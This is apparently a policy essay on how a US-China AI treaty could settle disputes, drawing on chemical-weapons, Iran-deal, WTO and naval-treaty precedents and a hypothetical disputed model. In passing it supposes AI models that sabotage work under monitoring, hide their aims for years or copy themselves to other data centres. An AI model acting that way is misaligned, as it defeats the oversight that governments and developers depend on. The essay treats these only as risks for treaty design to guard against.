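MIRI has proposed two decision rules. Article III of its earlier draft treaty, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a council of 15 countries. If the council could not reach consensus on a technical change within 24 hours, a majority would decide. In the later draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the only initial members, and no proposal would pass unless both agreed. The later rule is more realistic because neither country would let others outvote it on a matter of national security, but with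 only two members, every disagreement would end in deadlock.

The later draft also gives each government a veto where a veto could do the most harm. Both must approve a short-notice inspection, so a government hiding a data centre could block the search for it. The technical body can order a pause if a training run looks dangerous, but either government can veto the body's decisions. Read literally, the draft would let the US government cancel a pause on an American company's run.

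### How other agreements settle disputes

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its schedules of chemicals. If its Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If any member objects, a conference of all members decides, and it can do so by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

The convention's members first changed the schedules after the Novichok attack in Salisbury. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, and the official documents give the dates:

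- On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents.
- On 30 November, Russia made a rival proposal in five parts.
- On 14 January 2019, the council recommended the first proposal. In February it declined to recommend Russia's, because members disagreed about the fifth part.
- In April, Russia objected to the first proposal within the 90 days.
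- In September, after the convention's technical staff had found that the fifth part did not meet the criteria, Russia dropped it.
- On 27 November, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus.
- On 7 June 2020, the changes took effect.

The procedure worked even though Britain had accused Russia of carrying out the attack. A technical finding on one disputed item and the prospect of losing a vote gave Russia reason to compromise. But the change took almost 20 months, and would have taken about a year even without Russia's objection. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about thirtyfold in 20 months.

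The delay before a change takes effect also gives governments and companies time to avoid it. Costanzi and Koblentz note that Russia had announced it would demolish the institute where Soviet scientists reportedly developed Novichoks. If Russia finished before the change took effect in June 2020, it would never have to declare the site. An AI company could similarly use six months' notice to finish a training run, so a new restriction should apply provisionally from the day a government proposes it.

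The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme had a much faster procedure for resolving disputes. Any one party could start it, according to Iran Watch's *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*. A Joint Commission of the parties had 15 days to resolve a complaint. Foreign ministers then had another 15 days, and a three-member board could give a non-binding opinion. If the dispute was still unresolved after five more days, the complaining party could take it to the UN Security Council, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

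The procedure's most useful feature was that sanctions returned by default if the Council could not agree. RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal* describes how the Council would vote on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted, rather than one to restore them. If the Council did not adopt the resolution within 30 days, the sanctions returned. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto, while a permanent member that made the complaint could ensure that sanctions returned by vetoing the resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid.

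The parties could extend the deadlines by consensus, so the deadlines were less strict than they look. The three European governments first triggered the dispute process on 14 January 2020. By 4 February the parties had extended the discussion indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

In the World Trade Organization, which the critic of Plan A mentions as an example, a panel's ruling stands unless every member, including the one that won the case, agrees to reject it. An AI agreement could have a panel with one member from the US, one from China and one from a neutral country, whose finding would stand unless both governments rejected it.

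A government can defeat such a system by blocking the appointment of judges, as the United States did at the trade organisation, whose appeals body stopped working in December 2019. An AI panel would need a way to fill vacancies that neither government could block, such as drawing the neutral member by lot from a list both had approved in advance.

### One disputed model under two defaults

With many parties, a vote can end most disagreements. With two, the default (what happens if they fail to agree) often decides the outcome.

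Suppose the treaty's ceiling is a time horizon of 160 hours, scheduled to rise to 320 hours on 1 January. A hypothetical American model called Plover scores 155 hours, and the best Chinese model scores 80. Plover's developer wants to train it further and submits a safety case. American regulators accept the case, but Chinese regulators reject it because Plover's reasoning has become harder to read.

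**If deadlock keeps the ceiling where it is**, Plover stays at 155 hours. That is the right result if the Chinese regulators have judged the risk correctly, but China would have a reason to object even if they hadn't. If capability doubles every four months, the Chinese model will reach 160 hours by May, and the American lead will be gone. Beijing could also offer to drop its objection in exchange for chips. American officials could not tell a sincere objection from a tactical one, and might retaliate when a Chinese company next asked for approval.

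**If deadlock lets the ceiling rise**, Plover's developer resumes training on 1 January and could approach the new limit by May. The American government has little reason to answer China's questions, since it only has to wait. If China thinks the model is dangerous, it can do little except threaten to leave the agreement. Now suppose that the treaty plans ten such rises, that one government disputes each of them, and that each objection independently has a 5 per cent chance of being correct. The probability that at least one rise is dangerous is then

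1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

By default, the ceiling should stay where it is, because raising it by mistake might be impossible to undo, whereas a mistaken refusal delays some benefits. However, ten year-long refusals would double the length of a ten-year plan, and a treaty might not survive that. Either government should therefore be able to refuse a rise easily, but find it hard to keep refusing without evidence.

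One way to do this is to require the objecting government to say what test would satisfy it. The panel would have 60 days to run the test, and its finding would stand unless both governments rejected it. In Plover's case, the governments might already have agreed that monitors must catch at least 80 of 100 planted sabotage attempts. If the monitors catch 88, the ceiling rises in early March. The Chinese model has reached about 113 hours by then, so Beijing has benefited from the delay but has not caught up. If they catch 55, the ceiling stays and the developer has a specific fault to correct.

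The two governments may refuse to let a neutral scientist have the deciding vote on a matter this important. They might accept the panel more readily if they set the pass mark for a test themselves and the panel then decided only whether a model had passed. For risks with no good test, such as a model that hides its aims for years, the panel would have little evidence to judge by, and the ceiling would have to stay in place until both governments were satisfied.

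A compute cap is the exception. Because better methods erode it, deadlock should let its scheduled reductions go ahead.

### Emergency suspension and withdrawal

Sixty days is too long if a model is already copying itself to other data centres. Either government should be able to suspend a model or a method immediately, without the other's consent. The emergency power in MIRI's draft covers only general limits and lapses after 30 days unless both governments agree. It would be safer to let the panel extend a suspension for as long as the evidence supported it. The Iran deal also offers a useful deadline. Its Joint Commission had to meet within three days of an urgent request, according to the rules published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

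A government might use this power to spoil a rival's product launch. One protection is to apply every suspension to comparable systems in both countries, so that a government asking for one also halts its own companies' systems. That would not deter a government whose companies had nothing comparable, so the treaty should also limit how often each side can act alone. MIRI's draft similarly limits short-notice inspections to 20 a year in each country.

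The agreement would also have to say how a party can leave. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, it gave up its seat on the Joint Commission. Two years later, it tried to use the deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions. A legal memo published by Just Security (2020) argued that it had lost that right by leaving, and the remaining parties agreed. An AI treaty should specify in advance that a government giving notice of withdrawal loses its veto immediately but keeps its duties until the notice period ends.

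The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice to withdraw. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and remained bound until the end of 1936, which gave the other navies time to plan. A notice period would be less useful for AI, because a very large training run can take as little as a month. The notice period would help only if inspectors stayed in the data centres throughout. A government determined to race would probably expel them, but the expulsion would be a clear warning.

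Parties may also gradually stop complying without formally leaving. Iran justified breaking the deal's nuclear limits by pointing to the other side's failures. The European governments replied that Iran should have used the dispute procedure first, and Iran Watch thinks the deal's text supports them. An AI agreement should state explicitly that neither government may suspend its duties until the deadlines for resolving a dispute have passed.

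### Who could take part

These procedures assume that each government has an office able to judge a safety case and stop a company, but in mid-2026 neither had one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with authority. The table shows which bodies could take on the main tasks.

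| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Blocking a release | No agency with clear authority | Cyberspace Administration, which registers AI services |
| Judging cyber and military risks | National Security Agency | State security ministry, armed forces |
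| Negotiating | Treasury and State Department | Vice Premier He Lifeng; foreign and commerce ministries |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has more experience testing AI models than any other part of the US government. Five leading companies voluntarily let it examine their models. The government has had to improvise when it wanted to restrict a model. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable from the public.

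China has a regulator with more power over releases, the Cyberspace Administration, but its main concern has been online information. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do. The foreign ministry speaks for China on AI abroad but cannot direct the security services or the armed forces. Asia Society suggests that officials who rarely meet foreigners, such as Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, may have more influence over what China's negotiators can offer.

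Political pressure could weaken the testers in either country. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that a treaty cannot rely on independent regulators in China, because companies and local officials could gradually persuade them to relax the rules. American testers are not well protected either. The White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic, and officials reportedly told the centre in June to pause publishing its evaluations. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that in Plan A's list of possible failures, the monitoring works but regulators defer to companies or explain the warnings away.

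The agreement should therefore not take effect until each government has named one office with the legal power to stop a training run and has given it enough testers to meet the deadlines. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass a law giving CAISI or a successor powers it now lacks. In China, the Cyberspace Administration could supply the authority, and the Shanghai laboratory could supply much of the expertise. Both offices would also need staff cleared to examine military systems.

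The two offices could start working together before any treaty. Chinese requests to examine American models arouse suspicion in Washington, but anyone can download an open-weight model. The offices could test the same model separately, then compare their scores and investigate any differences.
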